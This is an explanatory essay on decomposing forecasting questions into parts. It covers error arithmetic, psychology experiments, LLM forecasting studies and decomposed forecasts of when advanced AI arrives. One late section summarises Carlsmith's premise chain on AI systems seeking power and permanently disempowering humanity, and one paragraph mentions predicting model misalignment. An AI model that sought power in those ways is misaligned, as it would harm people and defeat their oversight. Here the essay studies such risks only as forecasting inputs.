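Suppose a drug has a 60% chance of passing its trial, a 90% chance of approval if it passes, and an 80% chance of reaching pharmacies by the deadline if regulators approve it. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43%. The 90% has to be the approval rate for drugs that have passed their trials, because using the rate for all drugs would count the risk of a failed trial twice.

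When an event could happen under different circumstances, the forecaster can instead average over scenarios, using the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(S) × P(A given S) + P(not S) × P(A given not S).

If there is a 20% chance of drought, and the price of wheat has a 70% chance of passing a threshold in a drought and a 20% chance otherwise, the overall probability is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30%.

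### How errors combine

Suppose a forecaster multiplies two quantities and overestimates each by 20%. The product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one estimate is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% off. Independent errors produce both kinds of case, and the typical error comes to about 28%. For *k* factors with independent proportional errors of typical size σ, the product's error is roughly

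σ√k,

and for two factors whose errors have a correlation of ρ it is roughly σ√(2(1 + ρ)).

Independent errors only partly cancel, so the product is still less certain than either factor. In this example, multiplying the factors makes sense only if a direct guess would typically be more than 28% off.

Adding estimates is safer than multiplying them. If the four regional sales forecasts have independent errors of 20%, the error in the total is about 10%. If all four are 20% too high, the total is also only 20% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later chapter on the method, likewise warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

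### Large, unfamiliar quantities

MacGregor and Armstrong expected decomposition to help most with numbers too big to judge by intuition. People have so little feel for such numbers that nobody questioned a misprint in one of Armstrong's earlier papers, even as other papers repeated it. The misprint changed 66.5 million postcards sent to a Philadelphia radio station to 66.5 billion.

To test the idea, the researchers recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to guess quantities directly or to estimate parts the researchers had chosen. The experiment covered ten problems and produced 1,078 estimates. They measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the truth or the truth divided by the estimate, whichever is larger. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10. The table gives the average error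 ratio (geometric mean) for each problem.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error ratio, direct guess | Error ratio, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents to date | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
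| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition reduced the error on five of the six large quantities and increased it on three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a 20-fold median improvement for the large quantities, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Most of the improvement came from area, accidents and wheat, and the gains on shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance.

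The car accidents problem had the largest gain. At least three quarters of the people who guessed directly said about 1.5 million or fewer, when the truth was 24.1 million. Because nearly everyone guessed too low, averaging more guesses would not have removed the error. Working from parts moved the answers to the right order of magnitude. However, the reported error ratio of 1.9 probably understates the remaining error, because a quarter of these answers were still at least 20 times too low, which alone would push the average above 2.

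Direct guesses of the number of Argentine immigrants were already reasonable. The middle half ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, and the true figure was 2,800. The decomposition required people to estimate the population of the United States, a far larger number, and their median estimate was off by a factor of about two. People disagreed about each part as much as about the answer itself, and their errors were not independent. The middle half of the estimates produced by decomposition ran from about 4,000 to 550,000.

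Decomposition also did not make estimates more precise. Only 9% of the estimates built from parts were within 10% of the truth, compared with 11% of the direct guesses. Decomposition helps people avoid being wrong by a factor of fifty, which is useful only when errors that large are likely.

MacGregor and Armstrong recommend decomposition only when people feel unsure of the answer, the answer probably has seven or more digits, and people agree more closely about the parts than about the whole. They suggest first trying the problem on 20 people to check whether these conditions hold. Two earlier experiments that they reanalysed fit this advice. Decomposition had helped with all nine large, uncertain quantities, but it had raised the typical error ratio from 1.8 to 2.3 on five smaller ones that people broadly agreed about.

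Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) found less encouraging results in *Divide and conquer?*. They asked people for a best guess and a range of possible values for each quantity. Decomposition did not significantly improve the best guesses or the calibration of the ranges, even when people chose the parts themselves. It turned a tendency to guess too low into a tendency to guess too high. If that pattern is general, averaging a direct guess with a decomposed one should help, because their biases would partly offset each other.

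The tests that look most like long-range forecasting involve trends driven by opposing forces. The number of car accidents, for example, rises as people drive more and falls as driving gets safer, so one can forecast the miles driven and the accidents per mile separately. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum tested this on 12 annual series, including accidents and computer sales, with forecasts up to ten years ahead. Decomposition cut the typical percentage error by more than half on the nine series that met their conditions at least partly, and made little difference on the other three. However, these forecasts were statistical extrapolations from decades of data, and a technology that doesn't exist yet has no such data.

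### Probabilities of events

Breaking a question into parts can't improve most probability estimates as much as it improved the estimate for car accidents, because the errors are smaller to begin with. Someone who says 50% when the right answer is 80% is off by a factor of 1.6. Errors of scale are a problem only for very small probabilities, such as the one-in-100-million annual risk of dying of botulism that MacGregor and Armstrong mention.

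Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Judgmental forecasting*, reviewed 25 years of research and found that few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with direct forecasts from a control group. The successes they list are in time-series forecasting, where people did better when they estimated trend and seasonal effects separately, or judged the effects of several special events one by one. But many proposed methods rested on "an act of faith" that smaller judgments must be better. Decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if there are so many that people tire.

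*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew on this review to ask whether multiplying probabilities improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. The post found almost no tests of this, and noted that splitting a sales trend into components is a very different exercise. A commenter replied that it must depend on the decomposition, since some are obviously useful and others are not. The post also proposed an experiment in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts, some decomposed and some not, in under six hours.

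Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) ran an earlier, roughly similar test in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*. They asked 36 people to forecast real future events, including compound events, and also calculated the compound probabilities from each person's answers about the parts. The calculated forecasts were no better than the direct ones in calibration or discrimination. With 36 untrained people, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it is the closest match to what forecasters do when they multiply the probabilities of the parts.

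Averaging over scenarios improved accuracy in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996). Graduate business students judged the probability of answers to 32 general-knowledge questions, both directly and conditionally on a related event. Mathematically combining the conditional judgments gave more accurate probabilities than the direct judgments, and the combined probabilities were also more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers attribute the improvement to averaging, which reduces random error and pulls overly extreme judgments toward the middle.

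Some arithmetic suggests why the two methods might differ. Suppose each probability a person states has an independent random error of about 10 percentage points.

- A direct forecast has an error of 10 points.
- Three steps of 80% each multiply to 51%, with an error of about 11 points.
- Two equally likely scenarios, in which the event has a 60% and a 40% chance, average to 50%, with an error of about 7 points.

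In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived a general expression for this kind of random error. Shared errors widen the difference between multiplying steps and averaging scenarios. If the person puts every step 10 points too low, the three-step product falls from 51% to 34%, whereas putting both scenario probabilities 10 points too low lowers the average by only 10 points. Longer chains are even more vulnerable to shared errors, and critics of some forecasts about AI call the resulting underestimate the multiple-stage fallacy.

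Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can still be useful when a forecaster knows a great deal about one step and little about the whole. Regulators' past approval rates, for example, are much easier to look up than the chance that a particular drug reaches pharmacies by a particular date. Any gain in accuracy comes from having better information about the parts, because the multiplication itself adds none.

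### Listing the ways something could happen

The choice of parts also changes how people judge them. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. In their model, the judged probability of A as against B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where *s* stands for how much support for each description comes to mind. Spelling out the ways in which A could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, brings more support to mind and raises the judged probability of A. Spelling out the ways in which B could happen lowers it. People asked about death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" thus give a higher figure than people asked simply about death from natural causes, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

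Naming heart disease may suggest to people that it matters, so Tversky and Koehler ran a test without such a hint. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100. Unpacking also affected Stanford physicians' judgments of a hypothetical emergency patient. The experts and foxes whose probabilities for scenarios in which Canada broke up added up to far more than 1 had made the same kind of error.

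Unpacking doesn't always push probabilities up. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples of a category had no effect on judgments, while listing atypical ones lowered them. Support theory in its original form can't explain that drop. People also judge an outcome less likely when they are told a low probability for every pathway to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, tested whether this effect occurs because people misread or mishandle the numbers, rather than because they think up reasons why the outcome won't happen.

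The number of options a forecaster considers can affect the estimate. When asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week, a person may start near 50% if they think of two possibilities, yes and no, or near 14% if they think of seven days. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* records a 2025 replication by Ding and Feldman, who found the effect again in several of the original scenarios, though it was weaker. FORRT classifies the overall result as mixed.

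None of this shows whether the packed or the unpacked judgment is closer to the truth. People may neglect real possibilities until someone lists them, in which case unpacking corrects a mistake. But unpacking only one side is risky. A forecaster who lists six ways a treaty could collapse should also list the ways it could survive, and check that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1.

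### Tests with AI forecasters

Researchers can use AI systems to test decomposition on hundreds of questions, though what works for a language model may not work for a person. Bosse and colleagues randomly selected 500 of their 1,499 questions and had an AI agent write three to five sub-questions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast these without access to the main question. Gemini 3 Pro then received the sub-forecasts and the research behind them and made the final forecast.

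The sub-questions improved the Brier score (0–1 version) from 0.141 to 0.132. Forecasts with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of 10,000 resamples of the questions. This suggests that sub-questions help, but it falls just short of the usual 95% standard, even for a test that looks only for improvement.

Gemini's instructions were to use the sub-forecasts if they were helpful and not to anchor on them too much. Nobody multiplied the sub-forecasts together, so the experiment tests decomposition as a way of gathering material for a judgment. It also can't separate the benefit of sub-questions from that of extra research, because the forecasts with sub-questions drew on more searching, some of it two days more recent. A fair comparison would have given the other forecasts the same additional effort. The improvement came entirely from calibration error, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Discrimination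 got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. The sub-questions seem to have made the forecasts less overconfident or less biased, but no better at telling which events would happen.

Just telling a model to break a question into parts has little effect on the accuracy of its forecasts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 additional instructions on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. Asking for a breakdown into component events worsened the Brier score by 0.007 and asking for a Fermi estimate by 0.008, while asking for a breakdown by time period improved it by 0.008. None of these differences was statistically significant. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.03, which was statistically significant.

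Bayesian updating can work much better when a program does the arithmetic. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built a system in which an AI agent first calculates a base probability, from a model of stock prices for example. It then gives each piece of outside news a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that news would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. The system converts the base probability to odds and multiplies:

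final odds = base odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

A base probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Two pieces of news with likelihood ratios of 2 and 0.75 raise the odds to 4.5 to 7, or 39%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of news are independent given the outcome, so the agent has to merge items that share a cause to avoid counting the same information twice.

With GPT-5.4, this system scored 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.134 for the same model searching the web and writing an unstructured argument. But most of its accuracy seems to come from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a price or other value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the updates improved that only to 0.094. Cao and colleagues also compared multiplying the ratios with letting the agent weigh the same factors in prose.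 Multiplying scored better, at 0.076 compared with 0.082, but the test covered just 37 events, far too few to show which method is more accurate.

A combining rule learned from past cases may help more. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a program that predicts from training data whether an AI model will become misaligned, by combining four separate signals. A leading language model given the same signals distinguished models that became misaligned from those that didn't almost as well, but was much less well calibrated, so the program's advantage came from its trained combining rule. But such a rule, like the power used in extremising, can be fitted only where similar questions have already resolved.

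Choosing the right parts is difficult too. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name in advance the sub-questions their own forecasts would depend on, then compared these with the points on which repeated forecasts actually disagreed. The two sets overlapped less than they would have if the labels had been shuffled at random. For a question about whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model named the airline's cash and borrowing capacity, but its forecasts differed over details such as a standard bankruptcy-risk score. People may be better at this, but a forecaster who settles on one set of parts at the start can't know whether they are the right ones. The advice in the later chapter on judgmental decomposition is to break up the same problem in several ways and reconcile the answers, which at least shows how much the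 result depends on the choice of parts.

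## How have questions about the arrival of advanced AI been broken into parts?

Forecasters have broken the arrival of advanced AI into parts in at least four ways, with very different results. A forecast based on a chain of ten conditions gives a chance below 1% by 2043, while one forecaster's version of a trend-based model had a median of 2027. The two forecasts concern different events, and the rule for combining the parts also accounts for some of the gap.

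### Ten conditions in a row

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They use "transformative AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean the contest's target, which was roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. An AI that outperformed every scientist but was very expensive to run would not qualify, nor would a cheap one that couldn't do physical work.

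They gave each condition a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met. Each figure in the last column is the product of the probabilities up to and including that row.

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Someone invents a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
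| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress (such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan) | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

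The 16% for running costs lowers the overall estimate the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that meeting this condition requires computing at least 100,000 times as efficient as today's computers or the human brain.

Sanders explained some of the reasoning behind the 40% for fast learning in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. If the algorithms don't appear until 2038, developers will have only a few years to teach them nearly every human job. A Go program can practice on millions of games simulated and scored by computer, but a self-driving car can learn in simulation only what the simulator models accurately, so companies pay for fleets and human supervisors. Sanders struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor through massively parallel trial and error on children.

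Even so, running costs explain only part of the tiny total. Setting that condition to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises the total to 2.5%. Setting all three conditions about AI to 100% raises it to only about 10%, because the conditions about robots, chips and five kinds of derailment still lower it.

Progress up to late 2026 bears mainly on those same three conditions. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of about a working week is evidence that current methods go further toward general algorithms than many people expected in 2023. There is also some evidence on cost. According to an estimate in the AI 2027 timelines model, AI agents were already about 30 times cheaper than people in the typical case on METR's tasks in early 2025. But the condition requires AI to match human cost on nearly all tasks, including those it still fails, and progress in software is little direct evidence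 about robots. On regulation, forecasters have begun to model policies that would deliberately slow the leading developers, so a 30% chance of derailment doesn't look excessive. The risks of war, pandemic and depression shrink slowly as time passes. If the 30% risk of a derailing war were spread evenly over the twenty years, getting through the first three and a half would raise the chance of avoiding one from 70% to only about 75%.

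A comment in the forum discussion called the whole structure "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it requires separate successes even though one success could make up for another failure. Worse algorithms may be good enough if computing is cheap, and better ones can run on expensive chips. The commenter compared this to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will exceed the sum's mean, when each quantity varies symmetrically about its own mean. The chance is 50%, but requiring all five quantities to exceed their means lowers it to 1 in 32, or about 3%.

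Sanders replied that they had not made this mistake, since they multiplied conditional probabilities and expected some steps to come much faster once AGI was under way. This addresses the objection that they treated the steps as independent, but it doesn't fully address the objection about substitutes, which depends on whether the steps as worded are necessary. In another exchange, Sanders conceded that the estimate gave no explicit probability to some scenarios a reader had raised, and that including them would produce "much higher numbers". He also acknowledged that the odds of a derailment over Taiwan might depend too heavily on where factories make chips today.

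### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, had already named the general complaint in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination, with at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of the nomination, and he won it.

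Yudkowsky lists three errors that can push such a product too low.

- People forget to condition. A world in which Trump has won four stages is one in which he is a stronger candidate than he seemed, so the fifth stage should look easier. Even people who know the rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise moves them less than seeing one.
- They leave out other routes, so that some of the listed stages aren't necessary. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.
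- They choose middling probabilities. With enough stages, middling numbers make anything look impossible, and a sceptic has a motive to list more stages.

When a forecast multiplies many probabilities, modest errors in each can produce a large error in the result. Ten steps at 60% multiply to 0.6%, ten at 80% to about 11%, and ten at 93% to nearly 50%. Someone who says 60% at each of ten steps where 80% is right makes an ordinary mistake each time, but their final estimate is too low by a factor of about 18. The geometric mean of the probabilities in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain is 58%. If it were 79%, their answer would be 10%.

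Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a later encyclopaedia-style entry on the Alignment Forum, quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology". That goes too far, because the multiplication rule is a theorem, so any error must come from the wording of the steps or the numbers assigned to them. His other target, Jeff Kaufman, had multiplied many possible failures to estimate the chance that freezing one's body leads to revival. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and readers on his side complained that Yudkowsky had pointed to the number of stages without showing which of them was wrong. Kaufman had by then revised the estimate after discussion, removing steps that he thought very likely to succeed and most of the allowance for "other" failures. Nobody could have helped him make those changes if he had published only a single number.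 A commenter who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that listing can also mislead in the other direction, by making an outcome with many possible routes seem too likely. Ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance, give a total of about 40%. If the right figure for each is 1%, the total should be under 10%. Someone who is sure that advanced AI must come soon because there are so many ways to build it is as prone to this error as a sceptic is to the opposite one.

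### Computation needed and computation affordable

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, took a different approach in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which she meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For several years hers was the most detailed public model of when that might happen. It asks when the computation needed to train such a system will cost no more than somebody is willing to pay:

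P(transformative AI is affordable by year t) = P(computation needed in year t ≤ computation someone can buy in year t).

The left side of the inequality was harder to estimate, because nobody had trained a transformative system. Cotra drew comparisons from biology and divided her probability among six of them.

| Anchor | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | About the computation a brain performs while growing up, some 10²⁴ operations | 5% |
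| Neural network, short horizon | A network comparable to the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes of information, and very slow feedback | 10% |
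| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history, some 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of them suggests | 10% |

"Horizon" here is not METR's time horizon. It means how long the system has to act before it gets a useful signal about how well it did. For the three neural-network anchors, the computation needed is roughly

computation to run the network for one second × seconds per example × number of examples.

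Training takes tens of thousands of times as much computation if each example takes a day rather than a second. Much of Cotra's uncertainty was therefore about whether a system can learn long tasks by practising short ones.

For the other side of the inequality, she assumed that a dollar would buy twice as much computation about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion around 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of US GDP. The median result was about 2050.

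At those rates, a tenfold difference in the computation needed moves the date by about two and a half years while spending is still growing, and by about four years once spending reaches its limit. Ordinary errors in the estimate therefore have little effect on the date. But the lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, which moves the date by more than forty years even at the faster rate.

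In 2022 Cotra moved her personal median to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. The revision came partly from changing the question, since she now pictured a lower and more specific bar, AI that can automate AI research. She also gave more weight to the possibility that short-horizon training would be enough. Yudkowsky had criticized the method in 2021, arguing that the computation nature used puts no useful limit on what a different design will need. Planes don't use energy as birds do, and nobody could have dated the first plane from a bird's metabolism. His objection is stronger against the weights than against the comparison of needs and budgets, which works with any estimate of the requirement.

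The forum commenter pressed a similar point against Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose 16% also depends on comparing computers with brains. The commenter argued that if a neuron did as much useful work as they suppose, AI systems should be nowhere near human performance at tasks such as recognising objects, yet AI systems had already reached it on many tests. Sanders denied holding several of the views the commenter attributed to them, including that machines must simulate neurons precisely. Cotra used the brain to estimate the cost of training a system once, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used it to estimate the cost of running a system for every hour of work.

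### A trend plus the remaining gaps

By 2025 forecasters had a trend in what AI systems could do, so they had less need for comparisons with biology. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the quantitative model that accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project. The model forecasts when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". This is a system that would let the company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The system need not come up with research ideas or do anything outside software.

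Their simpler method extends METR's time horizon. It starts with 15-minute tasks, which the best public system in early 2025 completed 80% of the time, and doubles that length every 4.5 months until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need. Then it adds a few months for making the system cheap and fast enough, subtracts a little because companies have better models internally than they release, and assumes that progress speeds up as AI begins to help with AI research.

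Lifland put the required horizon at 10 years and Jurkovic at 1.5 months. It sounds like an enormous disagreement, but its effect depends on the shape of the trend. Lifland gave 45% to steady doubling and another 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

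Their middle estimates give these waiting times from March 2025, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out the adjustments for cost and for AI's help with research.

| Time horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

The two thresholds are more than two years apart with steady doubling and eight months apart with superexponential growth. The choice of curve affects Lifland's date more than the whole difference between him and Jurkovic does.

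The forecasters preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to cross each gap between those well-defined tasks and real work. The figures below are median estimates for each gap, in months of progress at 2024's pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
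|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's forecasters were the most optimistic about longer tasks but more pessimistic about everything else, above all about work where nobody supplies a test to check whether the code is right. Lifland and Jurkovic had better data on longer tasks and on cost and speed than on the other gaps, which they estimated much less rigorously. With these inputs, the same model gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Estimating the gaps separately showed where the forecasters disagreed, which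 a survey asking each of them for a date could not have done.

All three then adjusted for factors outside the model, and ended at 2030, 2028 and 2033. FutureSearch's own account, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, warns that forecasting inside a framework makes it hard to consider every factor. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so new gaps tend to appear once AI systems have crossed the listed ones. The "anything else" row is meant to cover these gaps, but it has the least evidence of any row.

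### titotal's critique and the reply

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, examines the model's code as well as its description and objects most strongly to the superexponential curve. Each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still 2026.

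titotal found little reason to choose this curve, though a curve that behaves absurdly in the long run can still be useful over a few years. The simulation treated the 10% as certain, although it is one of the numbers that most affect the model's results. Two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted METR's eleven data points about equally well, so the data can't show which to believe. By 2030, one gave a time horizon of a few months and the other an infinite one.

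Another complaint was that the code doesn't match the write-up. The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores to find when AI systems will match the best humans, but the code instead uses date ranges that the forecasters chose. The fit also assumed that scores would level off well above the best human score. If they leveled off below it, AI systems would never match the best humans. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that help from AI made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the help was 3% to 30%.

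This last discrepancy came from a bug in how the model calculated AI's contribution halfway between today and a superhuman coder. If AI multiplies the speed of research by 1.1 today and by 8.5 at the end, the intended formula gives 1.87 at the midpoint, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and his colleagues acknowledged the bug in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* and said that fixing it moved the median about nine months later. With further corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, the median of the time-horizon method under Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

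They kept the superexponential curve. They argue that an AI more capable than humans at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, which a steadily doubling quantity never reaches. They also think that very long tasks mostly require general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that can manage a 1,000-year project is close to being able to manage a 2,000-year one. These arguments support some kind of eventual acceleration, but they don't establish that it had begun by 2025 or that 10% was the right amount. To the broader criticism that nobody should base decisions on such a model, they reply that people have to choose careers and policies anyway, and that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone.

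Because the inputs were explicit, a stranger could find a bug that changed the forecast by nine months, which is the kind of benefit that defenders of explicit inputs claim. No one could have found such an error in a bare statement that AGI might come in 2027. The reply gives a similar example from the other camp. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought Sanders's forecast was far too low. He looked into it and found that it assumed transformative AI would take eight to ten orders of magnitude more computation to run than GPT-4, which gave the two a specific assumption to argue about.

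### Changing the yardstick

The project replaced this model at the end of 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which tracks the computation and research labour going into AI and simulates how the research speeds up as AI does more of it. The new target milestone is an "automated coder", which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

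The original version still relied on the time horizon to decide how capable an automated coder has to be, and so it inherited the dispute between 1.5 months and 10 years. In mid-2026 the team added two other yardsticks. One is the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simple version assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

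months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that the uplift was 2 at the time, that its excess over 1 doubled every 5 months, and that the required uplift was 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

An advantage of using uplift instead of time horizons is that the forecast depends little on the level required. If the job requires an uplift of 32 instead of 20, the wait grows by less than four months. The weakness is that the forecast depends heavily on the current uplift, which is disputed. Surveys of Anthropic's staff had put it at 4, but staff may overrate the tools their company makes, and a METR study of developers had found between 1.04 and 1.2. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting there would lengthen the wait from 21 months to 44. The disagreement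 has therefore moved from how long a task a future automated coder must manage to how large the uplift is now, which better measurement could settle.

Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three yardsticks gave him nearly the same date. They are less independent than they look, because one person chose the inputs to all three, already knowing roughly what he expected. The team acknowledged that existing views might have unconsciously influenced the choices.

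### Judging the premises of an argument

Timing can also be one premise of a larger argument. Philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. It concerns systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power. Carlsmith judged how likely each premise was, assuming the previous ones were true.

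| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
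| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, though in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The premise about timing requires only that such systems become feasible by a certain year, not that anyone has built them or that they have changed the economy. Its probability also doesn't give an expected date, since a person who expects feasibility in 2030 and one who expects it in 2060 might both say 90%. We can get a rough date from Carlsmith's 65% if we assume that, from 2021, the chance is the same in every year in which it hasn't happened yet. That chance would be about 2% a year, and the cumulative chance would pass 50% around 2053. This is close to Cotra's original median, which is unsurprising because Carlsmith cited her work among his reasons.

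Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and forecast its premises. Their median probability for the final catastrophe was about 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's original figure. This is poor evidence that they doubted advanced AI would arrive by 2070. Carlsmith's other five premises multiply to about 8%, so timing alone could bring the total down to 1% only if the probability of the first premise, that the systems will be feasible by 2070, fell from 65% to 13%. Someone certain of that premise could still reach 1% by being somewhat more optimistic at each later step. Other surveys that ask only for the final risk are likewise poor evidence about timelines.

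### Why the dates differ

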